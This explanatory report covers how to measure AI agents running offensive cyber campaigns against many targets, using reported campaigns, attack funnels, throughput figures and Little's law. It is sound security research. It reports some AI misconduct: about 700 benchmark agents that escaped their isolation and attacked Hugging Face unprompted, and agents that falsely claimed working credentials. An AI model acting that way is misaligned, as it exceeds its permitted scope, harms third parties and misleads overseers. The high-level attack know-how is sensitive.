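# Measuring AI agents that attack many targets in parallel

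## What it means for one operator to run many agents against many targets

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and a computer on which it can run commands, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) calls a model cyber-capable if, with this setup, it can find a weakness in software, use it to break into a machine, and move from there to other machines. Criminals and intelligence services do this kind of work, as do security testers, who have the owner's permission.

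An agent is software, so a person who can start one copy can usually start a hundred. An agent instance is one running copy, with its own task and context (the text the model is working from). The operator is the person who chooses the targets and goals and directs the instances. A campaign is a set of intrusion attempts that the same operator or group directs towards a common purpose.

The word "target" is more ambiguous because it can mean a host or an organization. A host is a single computer on a network, and it can have several network addresses. An organization, such as a hospital or a software company, may own thousands of hosts and dozens of websites. "A hundred targets" can therefore mean a hundred organizations or the computers on one floor of an office building, so a count is nearly useless without its unit.

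Much of what researchers know about how well agents break into systems comes from two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. A cyber range is a larger, isolated network that imitates a real one and is used for tests and training. Most of these tests score one agent on one target. One of the few exceptions is *CTFExplorer* (2026), which counts how many web targets an agent solves within a fixed budget.

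### Many agents, many hosts, many organizations

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a single company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and had meant to keep them apart. The evaluation organization METR later sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. These figures are approximate because the investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, which they describe as often unreliable, and because a small part of the activity was missing from their data.

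In this case, seven hundred agents attacked one target, counting the organization as the target, so the number of attackers does not show how many victims there were. The case is unusual because the agents had no operator for the attack, which lay outside the tasks that OpenAI had set them.

A single agent can also work its way through many hosts on one network. In The Last Ones, a test range built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the agent has to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack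 simulations*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how AISI groups the steps into a chain of nine milestones leading to a protected database. An agent stuck at one point in the chain may never reach the hosts beyond it. Because all the hosts belong to one organization, the number an agent compromises measures how far it got into a single target.

Many instances can also work on many separate organizations. In a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against around thirty organizations at the same time. Failure at one organization leaves the others exposed, and each success adds a victim. In practice the arrangements combine, because an instance that gets into an organization may then move through its hosts. A campaign against thirty organizations could therefore reach thousands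 of machines, and it would look far larger in a report that counts machines than in one that counts organizations.

### What a success rate leaves out

Thirty intrusions is a poor forecast for an operator who starts 100 instances of a model against 100 organizations, even if the model completes 3 in 10 attempts on a cyber range.

A success rate doesn't measure how long attempts take. At a 30% success rate, 100 instances running continuously complete 30 intrusions a day if each attempt lasts a day, but only about four if each lasts a week. Range tests are starting to report effort as well. *RangeFactory* (2026) reports median times and tool calls alongside success rates, and tests the same chain of vulnerable machines in networks of about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible hosts. Larger networks had a moderate effect on final success but substantially increased the effort agents spent exploring. An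 operator who looked only at the success rate would miss most of that extra effort. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues more generally for measuring cost, using evidence from both offensive and defensive tasks.

A test that runs from start to finish without a person also leaves out the operator's time, so it cannot show how often a real campaign would stop and wait for the operator. If each intrusion needed thirty minutes of the operator's attention, the operator could handle sixteen in an eight-hour day, whether 100 or 1,000 instances were running.

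The instances can also share the operator's budget, an account with a model provider and a network connection. *Beyond Success Rate* found that failures at one model's provider measurably lowered that model's results, and that refusals under the model companies' usage policies could be the main factor in other models' offensive scores. Such a failure or refusal spoils one attempt in a test of one agent on one target, but it can stop every instance at once if a whole campaign runs through the same account.

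The forecast of thirty also treats the 100 organizations as copies of the range. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a study of agents for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in), found that overall scores hide differences between targets and that the ranking of systems can shift substantially from one target to the next. An average of 30 percent could mean that three in ten attempts succeed against every organization, in which case an operator who keeps trying will get into nearly all of them. It could also mean that thirty organizations fall every time and seventy never do, in which case further attempts gain nothing. A rate from a single range can't distinguish between these cases. AISI cautions that its range had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. It also says the finding applies to small, weakly defended networks to which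 the attacker already has access, and nobody knows what share of a real target list fits that description.

### Attacks on many machines before AI

Attacks on thousands of machines at once are much older than AI agents. Shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm began to spread among machines running Microsoft's SQL Server database software. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and this one needed no attention from its author once released. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 hosts in all. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), also by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, reported that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds early on. At that rate, one infected host would become 75,000 in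 a little over two minutes.

The worm did not keep that pace. After about three minutes, the infected machines were together sending more than 55 million probes a second, and growth slowed because the copies were competing for the same bandwidth. An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled only every 37 minutes yet infected more than 359,000 hosts, so the speed at which a worm spreads does not by itself determine how many hosts it reaches.

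Slammer could spread like this because every vulnerable host had the same flaw, so one fixed action worked on all of them. Healey led an investment bank's response to the worm. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) argues more generally that widespread vulnerabilities drive the scale of attacks, while careful deception is useful to a spy who wants particular information from a well-defended victim.

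Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research put the same divide in economic terms. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, separated scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of users attacked, from targeted ones, which take some effort for each user. He later gave the distinction a formula. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N users, then for a scalable attack, in the notation of Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*,

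C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N),

so doubling the number attacked adds very little. Spam is the standard case. As Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* explained in its report on Herley's 2010 talk, ten million phishing emails cost an equipped attacker scarcely more than five million. For every other kind of attack the cost is proportional to N. Herley puts anything that involves per-target effort on that side of the line, including an email written with knowledge of its recipient, and he notes that most types of attack belong there.

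The distinction helps to explain why so many careless people come to no harm, a question Herley also studied with Dinei Florêncio in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). An attacker who puts effort into each target has to choose targets well, which is hard. Suppose 1 in 10,000 potential victims would be profitable to attack, and the attacker needs 1 attack in 20 to pay off in order to cover costs. Herley shows that the attacker must then find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among the profitable victims than among the rest (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). Few features distinguish profitable victims that well, so most potential victims never face a targeted attack.

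By his arithmetic, if each attempt cost a hundredth as much and the gains stayed the same, 1 success in 2,000 would cover the costs, and the feature would need to be only 5 times more common. People would lose most of the protection they get from not being worth the effort of attacking.

### Whether tailored work can become scalable

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models could let an attacker tailor attacks to many victims at once. Until now, they say, attackers have almost always had to choose between a tailored attack on one valuable victim and a generic attack on millions of low-value ones, because only human labor could adapt an attack to a particular system and victim. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes the same bottleneck, in which attackers lack the capacity to exploit all the available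 vulnerabilities. A model that can read an unfamiliar system and adjust to it might supply the missing labor. Carlini and colleagues add that mistakes matter little to an attacker with many targets. If 10 percent of attempts fail because the model imagined a weakness, the attacker loses about 10 percent of the takings.

The security company Irregular's *Offense at Scale* concludes that the question shifts "from capability to volume", and that smaller organizations could lose the safety of being overlooked. Irregular has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the reasoning follows Herley's.

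One premise has strengthened since Carlini and colleagues wrote. They assumed models less capable than expert humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and AISI has since found Mythos Preview succeeding on 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. The premise about cost is less secure. Carlini and colleagues themselves conceded in 2025 that some of their attacks were still too expensive to scale widely, and by Herley's definition an agent that works on each target separately is not scalable at all. Its cost has the form

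C(N) = F + N · (a + w·h),

where F is the cost of setting up, a is the computing cost per target, h is the operator's hours per target and w is the value of an hour. For Slammer both a and h were close to zero. For a skilled human intruder h is large. Agents make h smaller and bring in a computing bill, so the total still rises in a straight line, only less steeply. A hundred networks like The Last Ones would take a human expert 2,000 hours, about a working year. If agents left the operator with half an hour for each, the same list would take 50 hours. The half hour is an assumption, and the whole argument turns on it.

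Agents might differ from worms in another way. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that against a given target the copies of a worm typically all fail or all succeed, because they all do the same thing. He asks what would change if each attempt were truly independent. With n layers of defense, each of which fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through is

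L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

In one of Lohn's cases, ten defenses each fail 43 percent of the time. Five independent attempts have about a 0.1 percent chance of a breach, and by the same formula 700 attempts have about a 14 percent chance. Adding five more defenses lowers the chance for 700 attempts to 0.2 percent. Lohn concludes that a few extra layers can offset an enormous increase in attempts, which is reassuring for a well-defended organization facing a swarm.

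This is less reassuring when there are many targets, some with hardly any layers of defense. Under the same assumptions, a single attempt against a target with only two defenses succeeds 18 percent of the time. An operator with a thousand targets can skip the hard ones. Lohn offers his formulas as simplifications and a starting point for debate, and whether instances of one model are anywhere near independent has to be measured.

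How far tailored work has become scalable therefore depends on four quantities. The first is successes by stage, meaning how many targets remain at each stage from listing through attempt and foothold (the first working access to a target's system) to full compromise. The second is throughput, the number of targets that reach a given stage per unit of time. The third is operator time, the attention a person must give each intrusion, which is h in the cost formula. The fourth is growth, meaning how the other three change when the operator goes from ten instances to a hundred or a thousand, and at what point the instances begin to interfere with each other, as Slammer's copies did.

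## Counting targets and successes

Calculating throughput, or the operator's time per intrusion, requires a count of successes. Published counts are hard to interpret because reports use the same verbs for very different events. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that in July 2026, an AI-driven campaign against Taiwan's government went on to "hit" the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Its source was Dream, an Israeli security company that had recovered the attackers' files. About the agency, The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* (2026) reports only that Dream found the agents had scanned it for vulnerabilities. A scan looks for weaknesses from outside, so the agents may never have entered the agency's systems.

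### From listed to full control

A funnel sorts a campaign's targets by how far the attack on each one got. A target counts at a stage only if there is evidence that the attack reached that stage.

| Stage | A target counts here if | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | the operator or an agent has put it on a list of possible targets | the list |
| Reachable | it answers when the attacker connects to it | a logged reply |
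| Attempted | the operator or an agent has tried to break in, beyond looking | a record of the attempt on either side |
| Foothold | the attacker has working access to one of its systems | output available only from inside, or the target's own logs |
| Credentials or data taken | the attacker holds its working login details or private data | the stolen material, or a record of the transfer |
| Full control | the attacker can administer the whole unit being counted | an action that requires an administrator's rights over that unit |

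"Hit N organizations" can refer to any of these rows, and the numbers in the top row are usually very large because lists take almost no effort to make. One group that used AI agents kept a list of about 170,000 web addresses on its server, according to Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations*. Another group scanned 14,653 addresses connected with education in Hong Kong and found 13 distinct vulnerabilities, though nothing suggests that AI agents ran that scan. The larger figure is the length of a scan list, and the number of successful break-ins is unknown, according to The Hacker News' *China-Nexus JadeProx Uses New TriBack Loader in Government and Healthcare Attacks* (2026). The 13 isn't a count of victims either, since one vulnerability can be present at hundreds of addresses or at one.

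Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed one agent through most of the funnel. The agent ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and accidentally exposed its operator's files on the internet, including the log of its session. In that session, it looked for computers running n8n, a program for automating office tasks. A search service listed 25,209 such systems in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them and probed about 40, most of which did not respond. Three were running versions with known flaws. The agent tried and failed to break into all three because the pages it needed required a login.

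Reporting zero successes out of 25,209 targets would overstate the strength of the defenses, because the agent made only three attempts, and an attacker who succeeds half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight. Unit 42 concluded that the margin of failure was narrow, since targets with weaker settings would have been open to the attack. That is true of each target, but the agent also scanned more than 50 other systems from its list and found no open page on any of them, so the weak setting may be uncommon. Even if only one system in a hundred had it, about 250 on the full list would be exposed, and a sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60 percent of the time.

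For later stages of an attack, the evidence is what the attacker obtained rather than what the attacker did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated attacker) who used Claude against European political parties and media. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 organizations that Anthropic calls tracked targets, or at least a third. The share of attempted targets would be higher if the hacktivist only observed some of the 42.

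A foothold doesn't imply that the attackers stole data. Investigators of an intrusion at Thailand's finance ministry found no evidence that the attackers had copied files out, according to Security Affairs' *Thailand’s Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*. On that evidence, the ministry counts as a foothold, not as a victim of data theft.

### Hosts and organizations

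In November 2026 Acronis, a company that sells backup and security software, described an operator who used 12 AI agents to target organizations in 11 countries. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* puts the number of organizations in the hundreds. In Thailand the agents found 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three.

Data left either three of the 45 universities (7 percent) or three of the 489 individual machines or websites (0.6 percent). In the second case, all three could belong to the same university. The wording in Cybernews fits the first reading better but doesn't rule out the second. Neither percentage is a success rate per attempt, because both denominators count targets at the listed stage, which the agents had already found.

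Reports on this campaign also use verbs that leave unclear whether an attack succeeded. Cybernews wrote that the campaign "hit" emergency services, banks, universities and military systems, but the confirmed breaches in its account were at universities and emergency services. In a press release, Acronis (2026) wrote only that the operator was "pursuing targets" in several countries.

The number of hosts better measures how much work the agents did, but the number of organizations better measures harm, because each organization has to deal with the breach and tell its customers. The two counts can differ by a factor of ten. In Thailand, for example, each university had about 11 targets on average. A report that gives only one count should specify the unit. eSecurity Planet's *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*, for instance, counts installations of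 a program, and one school can run several.

Counting accounts or records raises the same problem, with larger numbers. In the Taiwan campaign, the attackers mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 user accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. All 85 accounts could be on a single system, and taking a thousand more records from a database the attacker already has open would not increase the number of intrusions.

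Even the number of attackers needs a unit. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) says the operator described by Acronis connected "more than 10 AI models", while Acronis counted 12 agents. These are different units, because a single model can run any number of agents. The number of agents also didn't equal the number of simultaneous break-ins, because the operator had assigned some agents to write code, others to scan websites, and others to carry out the attacks.

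### Work by the agent and work by hand

In Unit 42's full case, the operator behind the n8n session tried to break into more than 460 targets, some through the agent and some by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that the operator took data from three organizations through a flaw in a remote-access product, and ran commands on 11 servers that host notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code. The operator did all of this manually, with conventional scanning and custom scripts, and the agent did not compromise any targets.

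Unit 42 doesn't report how many of the 460 targets the agent attacked and how many the operator attacked, so their separate success rates can't be calculated. Dividing the 14 successes by 460 gives 3 percent, which isn't the agent's rate or exactly the operator's. The 14 successes include both organizations and servers, and Unit 42 also found traces of another batch of attacks on an unknown number of hosts, whose list the operator had deleted.

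UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a university security center's retelling of Unit 42's account, correctly states that the agent compromised nothing. But it gives the total as "all three confirmed victims", which leaves out the 11 notebook servers. Unit 42's wording may have caused the error, since at one point it calls the three organizations "the three successful exploitations".

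The manual results are roughly a baseline for what the same operator achieves with ordinary scripts and no agents. Compared this way, the scripts had 14 successes and the agent had none. The comparison isn't fair, because the operator and the agent attacked different products with different flaws, but it is useful evidence against crediting the whole campaign to AI.

A person may have carried out the "manual" break-ins with code that an AI model helped to write. Unit 42 found signs that the operator had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the folders for developing exploits, though no chat logs survived. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its policies and that it had disabled an account it believed to be the operator's. A count should record who carried out each break-in and, separately, whether AI helped to prepare it.

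Sources can disagree on how much of an attack agents carried out. Dream's researchers called the Taiwan campaign the first end-to-end autonomous attack they had seen on a government. The Straits Times reported that Taiwan's digital ministry, which investigated from the victims' side, found a mixture of manual work and agent-assisted attacks. If the ministry is right, people rather than agents may be responsible for some of the 85 accounts.

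A study of the damage done with AI should include successes that a person directed. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in its report. A study of what agents can do alone should exclude these cases.

### One break-in, many victims

Some companies hold the data of hundreds of others. Anthropic's report covers several operators whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it. One of them broke into a company that provides software over the internet and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organizations. The attacker then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the systems of over 40 corporate customers. These tokens can open an account without a password. AI agents did nearly all of this work. In a separate breach of another software provider,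 an attacker who used Claude for reconnaissance and building tools took data from thousands of customer organizations.

The first breach counts as one intrusion but about 200 victims. The 40 systems may belong to customers already among the 200, so adding the figures could count some customers twice.

Suppose one operator breaks into 20 separate companies while another breaks into one software provider and, through it, reaches 200 customers. The second operator has ten times as many victims but a twentieth as many intrusions. Researchers measuring how much work agents can do in parallel should count intrusions, while a regulator who has to notify the victims needs the number of victims. Dividing victims by attempted intrusions can produce an absurd success rate. If the second operator had attacked ten providers and broken into only this one, the rate would be 2,000 percent.

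The customers also enter the funnel at the "data taken" stage, with no foothold before it, because the attacker has their data without having tried to enter their networks. If someone later uses the stolen tokens to enter a customer's systems, that should count as a separate intrusion from then on.

Breaches of this kind are an exception to the linear cost formula in the previous section. Once the attacker is inside the provider, taking data from two hundred customers costs little more than taking it from one, which makes the last step scalable in Herley's sense. This advantage comes from how companies store their data, and attackers had it before they had agents. A rise in victims after an operator adopts AI may therefore reflect a better choice of target.

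### Planned and attacked

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for an espionage operation that it links to the Russian state. Anthropic identified more than 20 distinct organizations that the operation targeted "in the actor's operational planning, reconnaissance, and live operations". An organization could be counted because its name appeared in a plan, because an agent had looked at its mail server, or because the attackers were reading its mail.

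Anthropic gives some narrower counts as well:

- The attackers scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organizations.
- They took mail records from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office.
- They exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components.
- They compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels.
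- They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

The last four lines add up to at least 14 organizations that lost data or control of a system, or slightly fewer if one appears on two lines. Comparing this count with the stated total of "more than 20" doesn't give a success rate, because that total is a minimum and there is no separate figure for attempts. The scans alone covered more than two dozen organizations, which is nearly all of the stated total or more, depending on how far past 20 it goes.

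The narrower counts show that the activity behind the "more than 20" figure went well beyond intentions, but that not all of those targets became victims. These counts are more useful because each has a verb that specifies the stage: scanned, took, exported, compromised.

### Checking a claimed success

An agent usually ends its work by reporting what it achieved, but the same model may have misjudged the attempt. In the log that Unit 42 recovered, the agent read a version number and concluded that a system was vulnerable to both of the flaws it wanted to use. Shortly afterwards it discovered that the login prevented the attack from working there. If the session had stopped one step earlier, its last message would have looked like a success. In the September 2025 campaign against around thirty organizations, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work.

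Attackers have their own reasons to check the successes an agent reports, since a buyer who gets a password that doesn't work is unlikely to buy again. One criminal operator in Anthropic's report had the agents' findings retested for working access before they went into the results. The suspected ShinyHunters members tested stolen credentials before using or selling them. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes an operation against many victims that had separate steps for exploiting targets, reviewing the results and validating access.

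Suppose agents claim 100 successes and 30 percent of the claims are false. Someone must check all 100 claims to find the 70 real successes. At ten minutes per check, that takes 1,000 minutes, or about 14 minutes for every real success. If the operator does the checking, those minutes count toward h, the operator's hours per target.

A researcher who needs only the total number of successes can check a random sample of the claims. If 12 of 40 sampled claims were false, the number of real successes would be somewhere between about 60 and 80. The operator has to check every claim, because a system is of no use to an attacker who doesn't know whether the access works.

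The share of false claims is not a fixed property of a model, either. Let s be the share of attempts that really succeed and q the chance that the agent reports a failed attempt as a success. If the agent also reports every real success, the share of its claims that are false is

f = q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + s].

Suppose an agent reports 3 percent of its failures as successes. On a test range where 30 percent of attempts succeed, 1,000 attempts produce 300 real successes and 21 false ones, so about 7 percent of the claimed successes are false. On a list of real targets where only 2 percent of attempts succeed, 1,000 attempts produce 20 real successes and 29 false ones, so about 60 percent of the claims are false. An agent that looks trustworthy on easy targets can therefore give a badly inflated count on hard ones, even though it misreports failures at the same rate.

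An outside check is evidence that does not pass through the agent. In a capture-the-flag task, this is the hidden text, which the organizers already know and can compare with the agent's answer. In a real campaign, the evidence can come from the victim's logs, stolen material that investigators recover, or a login that someone tests independently (for researchers, only with the owner's permission). A second AI model's review of the agent's report is a weaker check, because both may make the same mistake.

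Confirmation also has to cover the specific claim being made. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that attackers had used agents against government agencies in July. This strongly supports Dream's account because the ministry has no security product to sell, but the confirmation does not extend to the figure of 85 compromised accounts.

### What to report

For a count to be usable, a report must state its unit, stage, denominator, and time window, and how each success was verified. The report should also name the stage the denominator comes from, because the success rate among targets attempted can differ from the rate among targets listed by a factor of thousands.

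The time window is the easiest detail to leave out, and without it a count can't be converted to a throughput. In another of Anthropic's cases, a criminal operator attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. That figure includes a unit (companies), a stage (attacked) and a window (about four days). The same count over a year would be a much lower throughput. The figure covers attempts, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the companies the operator got into.

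A report on the n8n session that follows the rule could read: "In one session on 7 May 2026, an agent probed about 40 internet addresses, tried to break into three and gained a foothold in none. The evidence is the session log, which Unit 42 recovered from the operator's server."

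## Throughput and the number of targets in progress

If n targets reach a stage of the funnel during a window of length T, the throughput at that stage is n/T. The same campaign can have high throughput for footholds and very low throughput for full control.

The result also depends on the time window. A sustained rate is the total number of successes divided by the length of the whole campaign. A peak rate covers only the busiest stretch, and the shorter the stretch, the higher the peak. Suppose 440 successes fall at random moments over 31 hours, an average of 14 an hour. The closest two will typically be about half a second apart, so measuring only that half second would give a rate of more than 10,000 an hour.

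Concurrency is the number of targets being worked on at once. It can be high when throughput is low, for example, when a hundred agents each need a week per target. An operator who works on one target at a time could still finish 360 an hour if each took ten seconds.

### The PaperCut campaign

GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers by luring them to its internet sensors, has published an unusually detailed timeline of a large attack campaign. On 27 August 2026, the maker of PaperCut, a print management program, announced flaws in the software. Four days later, an operator who was probably a Russian speaker set AI agents to work exploiting two of them. The agents ran on OpenAI's Codex software with a DeepSeek model.

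Preparation took just under four hours, from an empty workspace at 14:44:55 UTC on 31 August to the first foothold on a real target at 18:39:39. The operator launched the full campaign at 08:30 the next morning, with hundreds of connections to the machine that carried out the attacks. The last foothold came at 15:45:35 on 2 September, about 31 hours after the launch. By then the agents had broken into at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organizations.

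| Window | Successes | Length | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst at the launch | 11 organizations | 26 seconds | about 1,520 |
| First hour | 78 organizations | 1 hour | 78 |
| Launch to last foothold | 440 installations | 31 hours | about 14 |
| Empty workspace to last foothold | 440 installations | 49 hours | about 9 |

The table mixes units because GreyNoise counted organizations in the early windows and installations at the end. The sustained rate falls from 14 an hour to between 12 and 13 when counted in identified organizations. This barely affects the comparison, since the burst is then 120 times the sustained rate instead of 108.

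Abdullahi (2026) put the burst in the title, *AI Agents Breached 11 Organizations in 26 Seconds*. At that pace, the agents would have broken into all 440 installations in about 17 minutes.

Chance can't explain the gap. At 14 successes an hour, an average 26-second stretch contains about 0.1 successes, and random clustering would almost never put 11 in one. The likely cause is how the campaign started. The operator spent almost 18 hours testing the attack and refining the list of targets, then started hundreds of connections at once. As with Slammer, the same action worked on every vulnerable machine. When an attack starts on all the targets on a prepared list at once, it succeeds against the easiest ones at almost the same time, and this can happen only once per list.

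After the first hour, the pace dropped sharply and then held steady. The other 317 identified organizations took about 30 hours, or roughly 10 an hour. By the last foothold of 1 September, at 23:12, the agents had entered more than 223 installations, about 15 an hour since the launch. They entered the rest by the next afternoon, at about 13 an hour.

GreyNoise doesn't explain the drop, but it reports that the operator noticed performance problems in the late afternoon of 1 September and changed how many tasks ran at once against American targets. It also reports that a web firewall blocked the attack on at least one host. During this time, agents were collecting passwords from the organizations they had already entered, which may have left less capacity for new break-ins.

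Forecasts should use the sustained rate. A list that yielded 5,000 vulnerable installations would take a little over three hours at the burst rate and about 15 days at the sustained rate. Even the sustained rate would hold only if the longer list were as easy as this one.

### After the foothold

GreyNoise also found that the agents harvested credentials at 280 of the 440 installations (64 percent) and obtained secrets belonging to the operating system or the network's domain at 147 (33 percent). A domain is a group of computers and accounts under common administration. The operator gained domain-administrator rights, which give control of the whole domain, at only 12 organizations.

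The 12 victims under full control can't be divided by 31 hours to get a throughput (about 0.4 an hour), because the 31 hours end with the last foothold and the operator returned to some victims only days later. The right period would end when the operator gained full control of the last of the 12, and GreyNoise doesn't report that time. The counts of 280 and 147 have the same problem, although credential harvesting began within a minute of the launch.

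GreyNoise reports that, at the organizations where the operator succeeded, getting from a foothold to domain-administrator control took between 5 and 144 minutes. Because there were gaps of several days between the two stages, these figures must be working times that exclude the days when nobody was pursuing the victim. GreyNoise also reports that this step took seven minutes at an American high school. Even if all the rest took 144 minutes, the twelve organizations required about 24 hours of work in total, and possibly as little as three or four.

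So the operator could have gained full control of all twelve within a day, even one at a time. GreyNoise attributes the delays to the operator's inaction. It does not say how many of the other victims the operator tried and failed to take over. Twelve successes in twelve serious attempts would mean the agents were very good at this step and the operator was in no hurry, while twelve in 400 would mean the agents failed on most of these networks.

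The figure of 12 may be slightly off. In GreyNoise's timeline, the operator confirmed domain-administrator control at the first real target, in Australia, on the evening of 31 August, but GreyNoise's breakdown by country lists none of the 12 in Australia.

### Little's law

Throughput, concurrency and the time each target takes are tied together by a result from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. John Little proved it in 1961:

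L = λW,

where L is the average number of targets in progress, λ (lambda) is the number that enter per unit of time, and W is the average time each one spends in progress. If an operator starts ten targets a day and each takes three days, an average of 30 are in progress.

We can prove this by counting the same target-hours in two ways. Suppose N targets start and finish within a window of length T. Each target is in progress for an average of W hours, so the total is N·W target-hours. An average of L targets are in progress during the window, so the total is also L·T. Therefore L = (N/T)·W, and N/T is λ.

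Nothing in this argument depends on how the durations vary, on the order in which the operator takes the targets, or on whether they arrive steadily. It does have three conditions:

- All three quantities must cover the same targets. If λ counts every attempt, W must be the average over every attempt, failures included.
- W must be the mean. With a few very long attempts, the median can be far lower.
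- Targets must leave about as fast as they enter, or the window must be long compared with W. Otherwise many targets are still in progress when the window closes, and nobody yet knows how long they will take.

The meaning of L also depends on how W is defined. If W runs from the first action on a target to the last, L includes targets that sit untouched while the operator sleeps. If W covers only working time, L is the average concurrency. A PaperCut victim that sat idle for three days and took one hour of work would add 73 target-hours under the first definition and one under the second.

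Rearranging the law gives W = L/λ, which helps to interpret a claim about the number of agents. GreyNoise reports hundreds of agents and about 14 footholds an hour. If 200 agents had worked without a break for the 31 hours, each foothold would have taken 14 agent-hours on average. But the burst shows that some took seconds, so either the agents must have spent most of their time on failed attempts or on victims they had already entered, or far fewer than 200 were usually running.

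### The Cairn campaign

For a second campaign, we can use the law to calculate a number that no report gives. Cairn is an open-source program that gives an AI model a goal and runs it in a loop, where the model chooses one action at a time. The loop ends when the model judges that it has met the goal, when it runs out of options, or when the operator stops it. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen copies of Cairn that attackers had left exposed on the internet, and he watched them run.

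A Chinese-speaking operator ran the busiest operation, which began on 25 September 2026 with online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October, about three weeks later, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had breached sites belonging to more than 100 companies, according to the Reuters report in The Business Times, *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*.

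Over the three weeks (504 hours), the operator started on about 2.4 sites an hour, and the agents breached about 0.2 an hour, or five a day. Reuters reports that "successful intrusions typically took around 23 hours" but doesn't say how long the failures took, which is also needed to calculate how many sites were in progress at once.

If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, Little's law gives

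L = (1,200 / 504) × 23 ≈ 55 sites.

With only the successes in the calculation, it gives

L = (100 / 504) × 23 ≈ 5 sites.

The 5 is the average number of attempts in progress that would eventually succeed. The full number has to be higher, because the operator couldn't know in advance which attempts those were. Adding the roughly 1,100 failures with their own average duration, F hours, gives

L = 4.6 + 2.2 · F.

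| Average length of a failed attempt | Average number of sites in progress |
|---|---|
| close to zero | about 5 |
| 5 hours | about 15 |
| 23 hours | about 55 |
| 50 hours | about 114 |

A floor of 5 is therefore certain, if the reported figures are right, but 55 is no ceiling.

The available evidence on how long failed attempts last is mixed. A Russian summary of NorForge's findings, *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), mentions attempts that ended early, which would lower the average. But agents in a loop like Cairn's can also continue for a long time without success. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes a case reported by Amazon's security researchers in which agents attacked a university in East Asia. The agents spent about 16 hours on one server and over six hours guessing passwords,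 without success. They then found a flaw in another application and went from studying it to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

If the operator had stopped those agents after 20 hours, the university would have counted as a failure that lasted 20 hours, so the length of a failed attempt depends partly on when the operator stops it. A report of the same intrusion could accurately give its duration as 11 minutes or as nearly a day, depending on whether it measures from the start of the successful approach or from the first attempt on the target. Little's law requires measuring from the first attempt, because the target occupied agents the whole time.

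Persisting with failing targets reduces throughput. Suppose the Cairn operator could keep 55 sites in progress and failures took 23 hours. If the agents could recognize a hopeless site after five hours, the average time per site would fall from 23 hours to 6.5, and the same 55 slots would produce 3.5 times as many breaches, as long as the supply of similar sites lasted. The gain disappears if the early cut-off also removes sites that the agents would have breached on the second day, such as the university in Amazon's case.

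### How the 23 hours changed meaning

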